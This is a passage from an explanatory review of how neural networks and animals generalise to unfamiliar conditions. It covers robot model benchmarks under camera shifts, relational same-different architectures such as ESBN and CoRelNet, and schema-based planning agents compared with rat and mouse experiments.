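| MCF-Proto | 97.7 | 69.7 | 98.3 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 82.1 |
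| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 81.5 | 37.2 | 77.1 |

MCF-Proto reached 69.7% under camera changes, ten points above OpenVLA-OFT, and led by 29 points when the arm started in a new pose. The OpenVLA-OFT figures in these comparisons come from the unfiltered set of variants. On the final benchmark, which is slightly harder, OpenVLA-OFT scored 56.4% under camera changes and 31.9% with new starting poses.

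The local frame doesn't remove the geometric problem. When the camera moves, the drawer still faces the same way, so the network must recover the same rotation Rₜ from a different image. Nothing in the formula ensures that it will. The frame may still help by making the movements easier to learn. On the original LIBERO tasks, the average rose from 93.8% with an ordinary output stage to 94.7% with the frame alone and 97.7% with the full method. Yang and colleagues did not repeat this comparison under camera changes, so it is unclear how much of the 69.7% is due to the frame.

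### Increasing the severity

A single score for "camera changes" combines small shifts with large ones. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models under 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three fixed strengths. In the camera tests, the camera turned by up to 5°, 10° or 15° and moved by up to 1, 3 or 5 cm. The table gives five of the models' success rates at the mild, medium and strong levels.

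| Model | Camera shift | Brightness | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 68.5 / 46.0 / 31.5 | 74.0 / 75.0 / 74.5 | 65.0 / 34.5 / 0.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 58.5 / 43.0 / 29.5 | 68.5 / 67.0 / 65.0 | 56.0 / 26.5 / 2.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 63.0 / 46.0 / 29.0 | 62.0 / 66.5 / 61.0 | 63.0 / 63.5 / 53.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 66.5 / 62.5 / 49.5 | 62.5 / 68.0 / 66.5 | 65.5 / 66.5 / 64.5 |
| UniVLA | 46.0 / 28.0 / 24.5 | 56.0 / 52.5 / 45.0 | 4.0 / 0.5 / 1.0 |

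π0.5's score fell 37 points when the camera shift went from mild to strong, but it did not fall with a much stronger change in brightness. All five models lost at least 17 points as the camera shift grew, and only UniVLA lost more than four as the brightness changed.

The drop from undisturbed tasks to mild disturbances is harder to interpret. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of undisturbed episodes but in no more than 76% under any mild disturbance, even light image compression. Something other than the disturbances may have lowered these scores, possibly the limit of 220 time steps per episode. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) allows 520 steps for the Long suite, and a model that ran out of time on every long task could score at most 75%. But Chen and colleagues state the same 220-step limit for undisturbed episodes, and π0.5 reached 93% with five extra objects on the table, so the time limit can't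 be the whole explanation. Comparisons between the three disturbance strengths are safer than comparisons with the undisturbed score.

Strong motion blur reduced π0.5's success rate to 0.5%, but TBD-VLA still succeeded in 64.5% of episodes with the same blur. The blurred images therefore still contained enough information for most of the tasks, which suggests that π0.5 failed largely because of weaknesses in the model.

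Chen and colleagues also added irrelevant clauses to the instructions. A single extra clause cut OpenVLA-OFT's success to 0.5%, while π0.5 stayed at 69.0%. In the earlier test, a blank instruction had barely affected OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite. The two tests used different trained versions of the model, but together they suggest that a model can make little use of an instruction's meaning and still fail when the text looks unfamiliar.

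## Rules about same and different applied to unfamiliar shapes

In the robot tests, the camera's view of a bowl could change, but the object was still a bowl. Some rules, though, don't mention any particular object. For example, "the third shape is the same as the first" applies equally to stars, letters and shapes nobody has drawn before. An agent that has learned this rule can in principle follow it with unfamiliar shapes on the first attempt, because it can compare the shapes to see which match. It needs no feedback, unlike the robot at the junction, which cannot tell from a triangle alone which way to turn.

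For years, neural networks did poorly at applying same-different rules to unfamiliar shapes. Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, contrast them with newborn ducklings, which can learn the concept of sameness from a single example. In follow-up work by the same researchers, image networks could not transfer the concept to new objects even after hundreds of thousands of examples. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, attribute such failures to the difficulty of flexibly combining information spread across a network. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, designed the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) to overcome this difficulty.

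### A memory with two columns

ESBN receives the images of a problem one at a time. An encoder turns image t into an embedding zₜ, a vector of 128 numbers. A second network, the controller, learns the rule and gives the answer, but it never receives an embedding. The two networks interact only through a memory with two columns, one for embeddings and one for keys, which are vectors the controller produces.

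The memory is empty at the start of each problem. When an image arrives, ESBN compares its embedding with every stored embedding zᵢ by taking their dot product, which means multiplying matching components and adding the results. A higher dot product counts as a closer match. The memory then returns a weighted average of the stored keys kᵢ and a confidence value:

retrieved key = g Σᵢ wᵢkᵢ, with wᵢ proportional to exp(zₜ · zᵢ)

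confidence = g Σᵢ wᵢ σ(γ zₜ · zᵢ + β)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, γ and β are learned constants, and g is a gate that the controller opens or closes. The retrieved key and the confidence are the controller's only input at the next step. Finally, the model adds a row to memory, with the controller's latest key in one column and zₜ in the other.

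Suppose the images are a star, a moon and another star. The first star's embedding goes into the first row of the memory, beside key k₁. When the moon arrives, the memory has only one row, so that row's weight is 1 however poor the match. The controller receives k₁ with low confidence, and the moon's embedding goes into the second row, beside k₂. The second star matches the first row, so the controller receives k₁ again, this time with high confidence. The letters A, B, A would give the controller the same sequence of inputs. Each row of the memory binds a role, such as "first shape", to the shape that fills it.

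The example also explains why ESBN's accuracy at telling whether two images were the same fell from 100% to 50%, the level of guessing, when Webb and colleagues removed the confidence value. With one row in the memory, the retrieved key is k₁ whether or not the images match, so only the confidence value distinguishes the two cases.

The controller seems to learn roles. In a task that begins with three different shapes, the keys it wrote for the first three positions were nearly the same for new shapes as for training shapes.

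### Four tasks and 100 shapes

Webb and colleagues tested ESBN on four tasks, using small images of 100 characters from different writing systems and symbol sets.

- *Same/different*: say whether two shapes are the same.
- *Relational match-to-sample*: given a pair of shapes that are either the same or different, choose which of two other pairs shows the same relation.
- *Distribution-of-three*: the first row holds three shapes and the second holds the same three in any order, with the last one missing. Choose the missing shape from four options.
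- *Identity rules*: the first row follows the pattern ABA, ABB or AAA. Choose the shape that completes the same pattern in the second row. The task is a visual version of an experiment in which seven-month-old infants recognised such patterns in spoken syllables.

The researchers tested the networks only on shapes withheld from training. In the hardest conditions, they withheld 95 shapes and left five for training, except in the same/different task, which needs only two shapes. Two shapes allow four training problems. The table gives accuracy in these conditions, averaged over ten networks, for ESBN and four of the six alternatives. The transformer is the architecture behind large language models. The Neural Turing Machine has an external memory, but its controller receives the embeddings.

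| Model | Same/different (98 withheld) | Match-to-sample (95 withheld) | Distribution-of-three (95 withheld) | Identity rules (95 withheld) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESBN | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.7 | 99.2 |
| Transformer | 72.3 | 79.8 | 32.1 | 67.1 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 53.3 | 80.1 | 34.0 | 64.9 |
| Recurrent network without memory | 54.8 | 60.7 | 34.8 | 62.5 |
| Relation Network | 66.8 | 79.6 | 26.5 | 41.4 |
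| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

ESBN's advantage shrinks when the networks train on more shapes. With 15 training shapes instead of five, the transformer scored between 92% and 100% on all four tasks. More varied training examples can therefore partly substitute for a special architecture, as varied backgrounds did in the platform game.

ESBN's performance depends on normalisation as well as memory. All the models in the table normalise their embeddings across the images of a problem, so that each component describes an image relative to the others. Without this step, ESBN scored 50% on same/different, 51% on match-to-sample and 62% on distribution-of-three in the same conditions, though it still scored 95% on identity rules.

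In another test, the researchers replaced the encoder with a random, untrained one. ESBN still scored between 94% and 100% in the hardest conditions, while the transformer fell to about chance. For these tasks, then, ESBN's encoder does not have to be trained on shapes, as long as it gives identical images identical embeddings and different images different ones.

### The relational bottleneck

In *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023) describe ESBN as one example of a *relational bottleneck*. This is any mechanism that passes on only the relations between objects, such as how similar they are, and withholds the objects' own features.

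The simplest version is CoRelNet, which Kerg, Mittal and colleagues (2022) introduced in *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks*. It has no memory or controller. It computes a matrix of dot products between every pair of embeddings, rescales the values, and passes only this matrix to an ordinary network.

If the star in the earlier ABA pattern has the embedding (1, 0, 0) and the moon has (0, 1, 0), the dot product of the two stars is 1 and that of a star and the moon is 0. Replacing the star with a shape whose embedding is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the moon with one whose embedding is (0.8, −0.6, 0) changes every embedding but leaves the dot products at 1 and 0, so the network receives the same matrix and must give the same answer. With real embeddings, two different shapes may have a similarity of 0.2 or 0.3, which doesn't matter as long as the network can still separate matches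 from mismatches.

The argument fails if the second star looks slightly different from the first. Suppose the second star has moved to the right, where the moon also is, and its embedding is now about (0.4, 0.6, 0.7). A network that counts any similarity above 0.5 as a match will classify the pattern as ABB.

| Pair | Star, moon, star | Two other shapes | Star, moon, shifted star |
|---|---|---|---|
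| First and second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First and third | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second and third | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Pattern | ABA | ABA | ABB |

The network still applies the same rule correctly to the similarities it receives. The error is in judging which shapes are the same.

Kerg and colleagues found that CoRelNet generalised at least as well as ESBN. They also found that it generalised worse when its final network received the embeddings as well as the similarities. The extra information let the network memorise the training shapes. When judging whether two rows of new shapes followed the same pattern, CoRelNet scored 97.7% and a transformer scored 50.3%.

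The order was reversed when the task was to say whether two objects matched in colour, shape, both or neither. CoRelNet scored 47.2% and the transformer 89.1%. A single similarity score can show that two objects differ, but not how. *Relational convolutions*, a later design, use several similarity scores for each pair. *Learning Hierarchical Relational Representations through Relational Convolutions* (2023) reports that when its network was limited to one score per pair, only one training run in ten found a good solution to a task called Set.

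A relational bottleneck helps only if the relations contain everything the answer depends on. The robot at the junction sees only one lamp, which is identical to itself whether it is red or green. A bottleneck that compares only the objects in view would therefore remove the colour, and the robot would have to guess which way to turn. If the robot could also compare the lamp with those it remembers from earlier trials, it could repeat the turn that earned a point at a matching lamp. This strategy would work for any pair of symbols.

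Models can also use relations other than sameness. In *Beyond Transformers for Function Learning*, Segert and Cohen (2023) trained a transformer to continue curves using the differences between points instead of the points' heights. The sequences 2, 4, 6 and 102, 104, 106 have the same differences, so a rule learned from one also applies to the other. Segert and Cohen report that using only the differences helped the transformer extrapolate.

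### One inverted pixel

ESBN's test shapes were unfamiliar, but each was centred, and two copies of a shape were identical down to the pixel. Vaishnav and Serre found in 2023 that small shifts in position or random noise substantially reduced ESBN's accuracy. Kerg and colleagues had already given each shape a distracting background colour. A random encoder then did poorly because it had not been trained to ignore differences in colour, and even trained encoders had difficulty.

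In *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, Puebla and Bowers (2024) examined the cause by training ten copies of ESBN on a same/different task with each shape alone in its own image. When the shapes were centred, ESBN learned the task quickly and answered perfectly on 13 sets of images in other visual styles. When the shapes appeared at random positions, it could not learn the task at all.

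Puebla and Bowers then showed the successful networks two copies of an image of random noise, varying the number of pixels inverted in the second copy. The networks gave a probability of almost 1 that the images were the same when no pixels were inverted, but almost 0 when a single pixel was. Puebla and Bowers conclude that ESBN had compared whole images, not the objects in them, and had relied on a shortcut in its test data. All the learning had taken place in the controller, and the encoder had not changed during training.

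The normalisation step may explain why the networks were so sensitive. In same/different, it works on just two images. Subtracting the mean of two numbers and dividing by their standard deviation turns any two unequal numbers into +1 and −1. For example, 0.1 and 0.9 give the same result as 0.500 and 0.501, and only exactly equal numbers give 0 and 0. A tiny difference between two embeddings therefore becomes as large as a complete difference. This would also explain why the encoder did not change, because a small adjustment to it would leave every +1 and −1 the same and give training nothing to improve. This explanation assumes that Puebla and Bowers kept the normalisation, which is likely, since ESBN had failed to learn same/different without it.

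The original result now supports a narrower claim than the near-perfect scores suggest. ESBN can apply a rule to unfamiliar shapes once something has established which shapes match. But it can reliably match only identical images, so even a slight irrelevant change, such as a shift in position, makes it fail.

### Finding the objects first

Webb and several co-workers answered earlier criticisms by saying that ESBN presupposes a separate system for picking out objects. Puebla and Bowers reject this defence because each object in their tests was already alone in its image. Even when objects are separated, the encoder must describe an object's appearance independently of its position, or it will treat a shifted shape as a new one.

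A model called OCRA, which Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023) presented in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, tries to do both. It receives a single image containing all the objects. A method called slot attention divides the image among six "slots", which compete for pixels until each one roughly covers an object. For slot k, the model computes one vector zₖ for appearance and another, mₖ, for position. It then describes each pair of objects by

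rₖⱼ = (zₖW · zⱼW)v + mₖU + mⱼU

W, U and v are learned. The first term contains a single number, the similarity of the two objects' appearance, multiplied by a fixed vector. The other terms indicate which positions the comparison refers to. A transformer reads these descriptions and gives the answer.

The researchers trained the slots on about 180,000 images of other characters before the model learned any rules. In the test, they withheld 95 of the 100 shapes and moved each object by up to five pixels. Removing parts of the model had the following effects on accuracy.

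| Version | Match-to-sample | Identity rules |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 85.3 | 92.8 |
| Fixed grid of patches instead of slots | 56.6 | 84.4 |
| No practice images for the slots | 58.7 | 53.5 |
| Appearance and position combined | 50.3 | 75.4 |
| No relational bottleneck | 63.6 | 76.6 |
| Guessing | 50 | 25 |

The bottleneck improved performance by 16 to 22 percentage points, but it did not help with match-to-sample unless the model also represented appearance and position separately. Connecting ESBN to the same slots did not fix its poor performance, mainly because slot attention assigns objects to slots in random order and ESBN could not track which object was where.

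Puebla and Bowers tested OCRA and five other models designed or thought to represent objects on a harder series of tasks, based on those psychologists use to compare animal species. The models trained on irregular outlines. The test images followed the same rules in 13 other styles, including filled shapes, arrows and rectangles that differed only in height or width. The table gives the average accuracy across these styles. Guessing would score 50% on every task. GAMR attends to one part of the image after another, CLIP-ViT was first trained on captioned images, and ResNet-50 is an ordinary image network.

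| Model | Find the matching shape | Same/different | Do two pairs show the same relation? | Relational match-to-sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRA | 83.4 | 73.9 | 65.4 | 62.5 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP-ViT | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |

On new images in the original style, ResNet-50 scored at least 93% on every task. Four of the six object-based models, including OCRA, did not score highly on relational match-to-sample even in that style, so they did poorly on this task partly because they had trouble learning it in the first place.

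OCRA led ResNet-50 by 18 points at finding a matching shape but had no lead on the two tasks that compare relations. Some of the new styles also require finer distinctions than the training images did. Two rectangles that differ only in height may have a similarity of 0.8, and a network trained on irregular outlines to treat anything above 0.5 as a match would classify them as the same. After training on nine styles at once, performance still dropped markedly on four others, except at finding a matching shape.

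Networks may not need a special architecture to learn same and different. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that ordinary image networks can learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a network trains on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly.

### What such a memory can bind

In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in general terms when a network can apply a rule to something new. They argue that a result inherits the limits of every component used to compute it that was fitted to training data. A model that learns a separate vector for each person it knows has no vector for a stranger. ESBN instead adds a row to its memory, and its controller works with keys that don't depend on who or what the row describes.

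By the same reasoning, though, ESBN is less well protected than this suggests, because it relies on its encoder and a similarity comparison to retrieve a key for an image. Rocha and colleagues criticise Neural Turing Machines because a search by similarity has no reliable target when an item is unfamiliar, and the inverted pixel exposed a closely related weakness in ESBN.

They also point out that ESBN's tasks involve only items that appear together in one problem. Inferring that Alice is Carol's grandparent takes two linked facts, that Alice is Bob's parent and that Bob is Carol's parent. The system must bind Bob to a middle role in the first fact and find him again in the second. ESBN's published tests contain no such chains, so they do not show whether it could learn them. Matching errors would also accumulate over long chains. If each match is correct 95% of the time, independently of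 the others, a chain of 20 is entirely correct only 36% of the time.

Language models raise the question of whether a network can develop something like ESBN's keys without a built-in bottleneck. A transformer also compares embeddings by dot products, but it then passes on information computed from those embeddings. The Abstractor, a variant that Webb, Frankland and colleagues describe, instead passes on learned vectors that refer to an object's position and contain nothing about its features. An ordinary language model would have to learn to keep position separate from features. A symbol-like mechanism inside it might be an internal vector that stands for "the first item", whatever that item is.

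The evidence from models' answers is mixed. Webb, Frankland and colleagues cite findings that large language models solved analogy problems as well as college students, after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Puebla and Bowers counter with a 2024 study by Lewis and Mitchell, in which this performance did not carry over to unfamiliar versions of the problems. Rocha and colleagues cite older studies in which replacing familiar names with invented nouns sharply reduced accuracy, and conclude that language models learn the appearance of logic instead of its rules.

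The scores alone don't establish that conclusion. ESBN's controller had a workable rule but still gave wrong answers when one pixel changed, because the matching failed. A language model could likewise have a general mechanism but fail to connect it to an invented noun. Distinguishing such a model from one with no general mechanism requires examining its internal representations, as researchers have done for planning problems with renamed actions.

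## A grid that keeps its layout while its symbols are reshuffled

Comparing shapes is enough to apply a same-different rule, but comparing signs doesn't help someone who knows how a building's rooms connect and finds a new sign on every door. The signs all differ and none shows which room is behind it, so the person can only find out by walking around.

### The Memory and Planning Game

In *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020) turned this situation into a small game. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid in which each cell has its own symbol. It sees only the symbol of its current cell and the symbol it has to reach. It can move up, down, left or right, or "collect", which earns one point if the two symbols match. After each point, the agent gets a new goal symbol. An episode lasts 100 steps, and the next one begins with the symbols in new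 positions.

Each episode starts with the symbols reshuffled, but the layout, the moves and the reward rule never change. Sixteen symbols can fill 16 cells in 16! ways, or about 21 trillion. Ten million episodes would cover only about one arrangement in two million, so an agent cannot rely on memorising them. It has to reuse the layout and learn which symbol is in which cell during the episode.

Earlier agents with memory failed at this. They learned to search efficiently for each goal, but did no better than an ideal player who forgets the whole grid after reaching each goal. Ritter and colleagues concluded that these agents couldn't combine remembered moves into a route.

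### A network that learned to plan

Their own design, the Episodic Planning Network (EPN), stores every move as a separate memory consisting of the previous symbol, the action and the new symbol. It attaches the current goal to each memory and then updates all the memories together, several times over, with the same weights each time:

Bᵢ₊₁ = f(Bᵢ + attention(Bᵢ))

Bᵢ is the set of memories after i rounds, f is a small network, and attention is the transformer operation that passes information between items. Another small network combines the result with the agent's current symbol and chooses an action.

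Suppose the goal is a sun, and the memories include "star, right, moon" and "moon, up, sun". One round is enough to work out that the moon is one step from the goal, and a second is enough to work out from this that the star is two steps away. The trained network seems to do something similar. When Ritter and colleagues trained a separate network to read the distance to the goal from the updated memories, each extra round made its readings accurate for more distant places. This continued up to six rounds, although the EPN had trained with four.

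After a few goals in a new grid, the EPN took the shortest path every time. It had probably not yet tried every move on those paths, so it must have inferred some of them from the layout. But its training took more than ten million episodes, or over a billion steps, according to *Graph schemas as abstractions for transfer learning, inference, and planning* (Guntupalli, Raju and colleagues, 2023).

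### One table for the layout and one for the symbols

Guntupalli and colleagues built an agent that stores the layout separately from the symbols. It treats its position s as the hidden state and keeps two tables of probabilities:

- The *transition table* T(s′ | s, a) records where each action leads.
- The *emission table* E(x | s) records which symbol x each position shows.

The transition table is the schema, and the entries of the emission table are the bindings. For the first few episodes, the agent moves at random. After each episode, the software searches for a single transition table that fits all the episodes so far, with a separate emission table for each. Nine episodes, or 900 steps, were enough to recover the layout perfectly. From then on, the agent keeps the transition table fixed and estimates only a new emission table.

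It does this with *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between two calculations. One uses the current tables to find γₙ(s), the probability that the agent was at position s at step n, given everything it saw before and afterwards. The other uses these probabilities to update the emission table:

E(x | s) = (sum of γₙ(s) over the steps that showed x) / (sum of γₙ(s) over all steps)

This is the share of the agent's probable time at s during which it saw x.

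A two-by-two grid shows how quickly an agent that knows the layout can work out which symbol is in which cell. The four symbols are a star, a moon, a sun and a leaf, so there are 24 possible arrangements. The agent doesn't know where it starts, and it stays where it is if it tries to move into an outer wall.

| Action | Symbol seen | What follows from the layout | Assignments left |
|---|---|---|---|
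| None | Star | The star could be in any cell | 24 |
| Right | Moon | The star is on the left, with the moon beside it | 4 |
| Down | Sun | The star and moon are in the top row, the sun is below the moon, and the leaf has the last cell | 1 |

The move down also shows that the agent must have started at the top left. If it had started in the bottom row, it would have hit the wall and seen the moon again.

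The agent reaches this conclusion gradually. If every entry of the emission table starts out equal, each starting cell has a probability of 25%. One update raises the probability of the top left cell to 55%, a second to 68% and a third to 76%, and further updates bring it towards 100%. But the agent can't locate the leaf by elimination, because the formula has no rule that each symbol appears only once. If the leaf is the goal, the agent has to keep exploring until it finds it.

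### What the designers supplied

Once it had learned the layout, the graph-schema agent earned an average of 26.4 points per episode, which Guntupalli and colleagues describe as comparable to the EPN's score. The agent explored before collecting, so it took about 18 steps to earn its first point. After that, it always took the shortest path.

Nine episodes and ten million are not directly comparable, because the EPN had to learn everything from rewards. It had to learn that "collect" works only on the goal, that it should avoid cells it has already visited, and how to turn memories into a route. Guntupalli and colleagues wrote all three into their agent by hand. They also built in the assumption that every episode has the same underlying layout.

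The exploration rule matters most for the score. The agent repeats "up, up, up, right" four times, which takes it through all 16 cells without a wasted step. This works only if the grid's edges join up, so that a step up from the top row leads to the bottom row. When the agent explored at random instead, its average fell to 17.3 points. About a third of its reward therefore came from a route its designers chose for this particular grid.

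A second test, One-Shot StreetLearn, changes the street plan every episode, so the agent cannot reuse a stored layout. Each episode places the agent in an unfamiliar city neighbourhood with five intersections. The agent sees a street photograph of its current position and another of its goal, and it has 200 steps to reach as many goals as it can.

| Agent | Goals per episode |
|---|---|
| EPN | 28.7 |
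| Graph-schema agent | 21.7 |
| Best earlier agent with a memory of past steps | 14.5 |
| Recurrent network without such a memory | 10.0 |

The graph-schema agent fell behind while exploring because its hand-written rule tries every action from every view before it starts planning. Afterwards it needed 4.8 steps per goal, which is optimal. Its perceptual task was also easier than the EPN's, since it received a unique code for each photograph instead of the pixels. The EPN had learned from experience in other neighbourhoods how to explore while pursuing goals. The two results suggest that a stored layout saves a lot of practice when the layout recurs, and that a learned exploration strategy is more useful in a new layout.

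### Places that look alike

Every cell in the Memory and Planning Game has its own symbol, but different places in the real world often look the same. A corridor might have four cells that show, from left to right, a door, a blank wall, another blank wall and a window. A model with one state for each appearance would merge the two blank cells and predict that a step to the right from a blank wall sometimes leads to another blank wall and sometimes to the window.

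The graph-schema agent instead allows several hidden positions, called *clones*, to share one appearance. It tells them apart by what came before. The first blank cell is one step to the right of the door, and the second is two steps. When the agent moves to a new setting, it can discard the appearances but remember which positions look alike. If the corridor's blank cells are now green, an agent that learns the colour of one also knows the colour of the other.

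Guntupalli and colleagues tested this on six simulated three-dimensional rooms with different layouts. They changed the colours and lighting, let the agent wander, and estimated a new emission table for each of the six stored schemas. The schema that gave the observations the highest probability counted as the match. The agent identified the right layout in all six rooms within 2,000 steps, and usually within 1,000, compared with about 50,000 steps to learn a room without a schema.

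In a set of simpler two-dimensional rooms, the agent needed at most 95 steps to find the match when it kept the information about which positions look alike, and at most 255 when it didn't.

### Models of the hippocampus

The clone model began as an account of the hippocampus, a brain region that animals need for navigation and many kinds of memory. *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) presents related ideas. Its neural network moves through many worlds that share a structure, such as a grid or a family tree, and learns to predict what it will see next.

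The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine (TEM) keeps a code for abstract location, g, separate from its sensory input, x. Ordinary network weights, learned slowly over many worlds, determine how each action changes g and correspond to the transition table. A second set of weights, which changes at every step, stores which x went with which g and corresponds to the emission table. To make a prediction, TEM updates g according to the action and then retrieves the x most recently stored with the new g.

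After training, TEM could predict what it would see on returning to a place from a new direction. Its accuracy in a new world depended on how many places it had visited, not on how many connections between them it had tried. The same network also handled family relations. Given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, it predicted that Fran was Bob's niece.

Whittington and colleagues also compared TEM with recordings from animals. Grid cells, in a region next to the hippocampus, fire at regularly spaced locations and keep their relationships to one another when an animal enters a new enclosure. Each place cell in the hippocampus fires at a particular spot, and these spots appear to move at random in a new enclosure. TEM predicts that the moves are not entirely random, because each place cell depends partly on the grid code. To test this, the researchers measured how strongly each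 grid cell fired at each place cell's preferred spot. The correlation between enclosures was 0.32 in rats and 0.27 in mice, close to the 0.31 in TEM. This supports the prediction, though correlations of this size leave most of the variation unexplained.

### What rats and mice carry over

Much of neuroscientists' interest in schemas goes back to an experiment with rats. Tse, Langston and colleagues (2007), in *Schemas and memory consolidation*, taught rats that each of six flavours of food was buried at its own spot in an arena. The rat tasted one flavour at the start of a trial and then had to dig at that flavour's spot. The rats took weeks to learn the six pairs. The experimenters then replaced two of the pairs with new flavours at nearby spots. After a single trial with each new pair, the rats still remembered both a day later.

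But when the same rats moved to another room with new flavours and a new arrangement, they learned no faster than they had the first time. They seem to have stored something specific to the first arena rather than a general schema for "flavours mark places".

In a newer experiment, reported in *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema*, Bhattarai and Dragoi (2026) trained rats to link six flavours to six arms of a maze, then replaced three or all six of the flavours while keeping the food in the same arms. The rats performed at about chance with the new flavours at first, because the new pairings were arbitrary. They reached the 70% criterion after 1.08 sessions on average, compared with 16.25 for the original pairs, and replacing all six flavours did not slow them down.

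The ratio of about 15 to 1 exaggerates the benefit of the schema. During the first ten days of the original training, the rats were mostly learning general habits, such as not entering the same arm twice, and these remained useful later. But habits can't explain how they learned the new pairs so quickly. The map of the room also mattered, because performance fell to chance when curtains hid the surroundings, even with familiar flavours.

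Mice can carry over the order of events to a new task, as well as a map. El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues trained 13 mice to collect water at four locations in a three-by-three maze in *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure* (2024). The mice had to visit the locations in a fixed order, A, B, C, D and then A again. The four locations changed from task to task, and some mice completed 40 tasks. A mouse that understands the loop should go straight from D to A on its first round of a new task, before it has made that trip. Experienced mice did this more often than chance would predict, and more often than they returned to A too early from B or C. The mice showed no such preference in their first few tasks.

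### A loop of four goals

In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) built an agent for a simulated version of the mouse task. *Active inference* is a theory in which an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and chooses actions it expects to reduce its uncertainty or lead to outcomes it prefers.

The agent has two levels. The lower level is a map of the maze's 105 positions. These show only six colours, so the map uses clones to distinguish positions that look the same. The upper level holds the schema, a cycle of four abstract goals. A table between the levels records where each goal probably lies. When the agent finds a reward, the table adds 1 to the count linking the current goal to that position. When the agent finds nothing, the table adds only 0.05 in total, spread evenly over all the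 other positions.

Van de Maele and colleagues tested this agent on 40 sets of goal locations, with 10,000 steps in each. It learned the cycle during the test. They compared it with agents without a schema, which they trained on either the first 20 sets or all 40 before the test began, and with an agent that chose its goals at random. All of them received the same finished map of the maze. The table shows how much better the schema agent did than each of the others.

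| Compared with | Fewer steps per round of four goals | Extra rewards per set of locations |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals | 249 | 1,056 |
| No schema, trained on 20 sets | 80.5 | 501 |
| No schema, trained on all 40 sets | 12.4 | 27 |

The differences in the last row could be due to chance, so a schema learned during the test worked about as well as advance training on every set of locations. The agent with that training still failed to master three of the 40. A perfect round took 32 steps on average.

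The evidence for the direct trip from D to A is narrower. After the first set of locations, the agent went straight to A when the setting that controls how closely it follows its best guess was high. At the two lower values, which encourage exploration, keeping the schema brought no measurable benefit on that trip. The designers also simplified the problem by making "move to the next goal in the sequence" the only action at the upper level. The agent had to learn how long the cycle is and where it closes, but not that the task is a sequence.

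In a harder version, the second and fourth goals share a location, so the order is A, B, C, B. At B the agent must remember whether it came from A or from C. The agent that learned the schema as it went along collected 386 fewer rewards per set without clones in its upper level than with them.

The agent behaves like the mice, but the brain may use a different mechanism. El-Gaby and colleagues found that 74% of the frontal cortex neurons they recorded tracked a mouse's progress from one reward to the next. If the brain stored the schema as the agent does, some neurons should also stand for stage B in every task. Among neurons that responded to a particular stage, only 24% kept the same stage in a new task, and chance would give 25%. El-Gaby and colleagues propose instead that groups of neurons act as memory buffers, each triggered by a particular step of the route and active a fixed distance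 further along the loop, so the brain would not need to bind abstract stages to places. Van de Maele and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and describe their comparison with the recordings as qualitative.

### When no stored schema fits

Choosing the most probable schema from a stored set always selects one, even if every schema in the set is wrong. A wrong schema can also fit well for a while, because incorrect bindings can compensate for an incorrect layout.

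Suppose someone builds a wall between the two top cells of the small grid. The agent starts at the top left, on the star. It tries to move right, then left, and sees the star each time because walls block both moves. These observations fit the old transition table if both top cells show a star. The agent can't distinguish a new wall from a new arrangement of symbols until it goes round through the bottom row and finds a leaf at the top right.

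Guntupalli and colleagues tested milder mismatches, using rooms that were larger or smaller than the stored schema or had a hole in a different place. The agent planned a route, updated its bindings when it failed to arrive, and planned again. As the mismatch grew, it gradually needed more attempts and ended up further from the goal. The agent could tolerate these mismatches because an adjustment gave every action some probability of leaving it where it was, which in effect let one stored position represent several real ones. Without the adjustment, the agent never reached its goal in the larger rooms.

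Known schemas can also be combined into a new one. In an environment made of four familiar rooms, the agent started with the stored layouts, considered every possible connection between them, and then revised the transition table. It recovered the whole layout within 10,000 steps, while an agent that learned from scratch still had a much poorer model after 30,000. However, the designers had specified where each room's exits and entrances could be, and if a room is unlike any of the stored ones, the agent still has to learn it slowly.

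The active inference agent can recognise that its bindings are out of date. One version stores several tables of goal locations and adds another when none of them explains its observations well enough. When sets of locations recurred, this version reached 95% of the best possible reward rate about 500 steps sooner than the agent with a single table. But this version's only schema is a four-goal cycle. If the task gained a fifth goal, it would respond to the poor fit by adding another four-goal table, which could not be correct. By contrast, some of El-Gaby and colleagues' mice quickly learned a five-goal loop.

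The psychologist Jean Piaget distinguished *assimilation*, which fits new experience into an existing schema, from *accommodation*, which changes the schema or creates a new one. Van de Maele and colleagues say that their agent only assimilates. They suggest that a sufficiently poor fit could also trigger a new schema, but they have not tested this. Such an agent would have to decide whether the poor fit came from wrong bindings or the wrong layout, and as the walled grid shows, its first few observations may fit both explanations equally well.

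## Lever puzzles that share a causal structure

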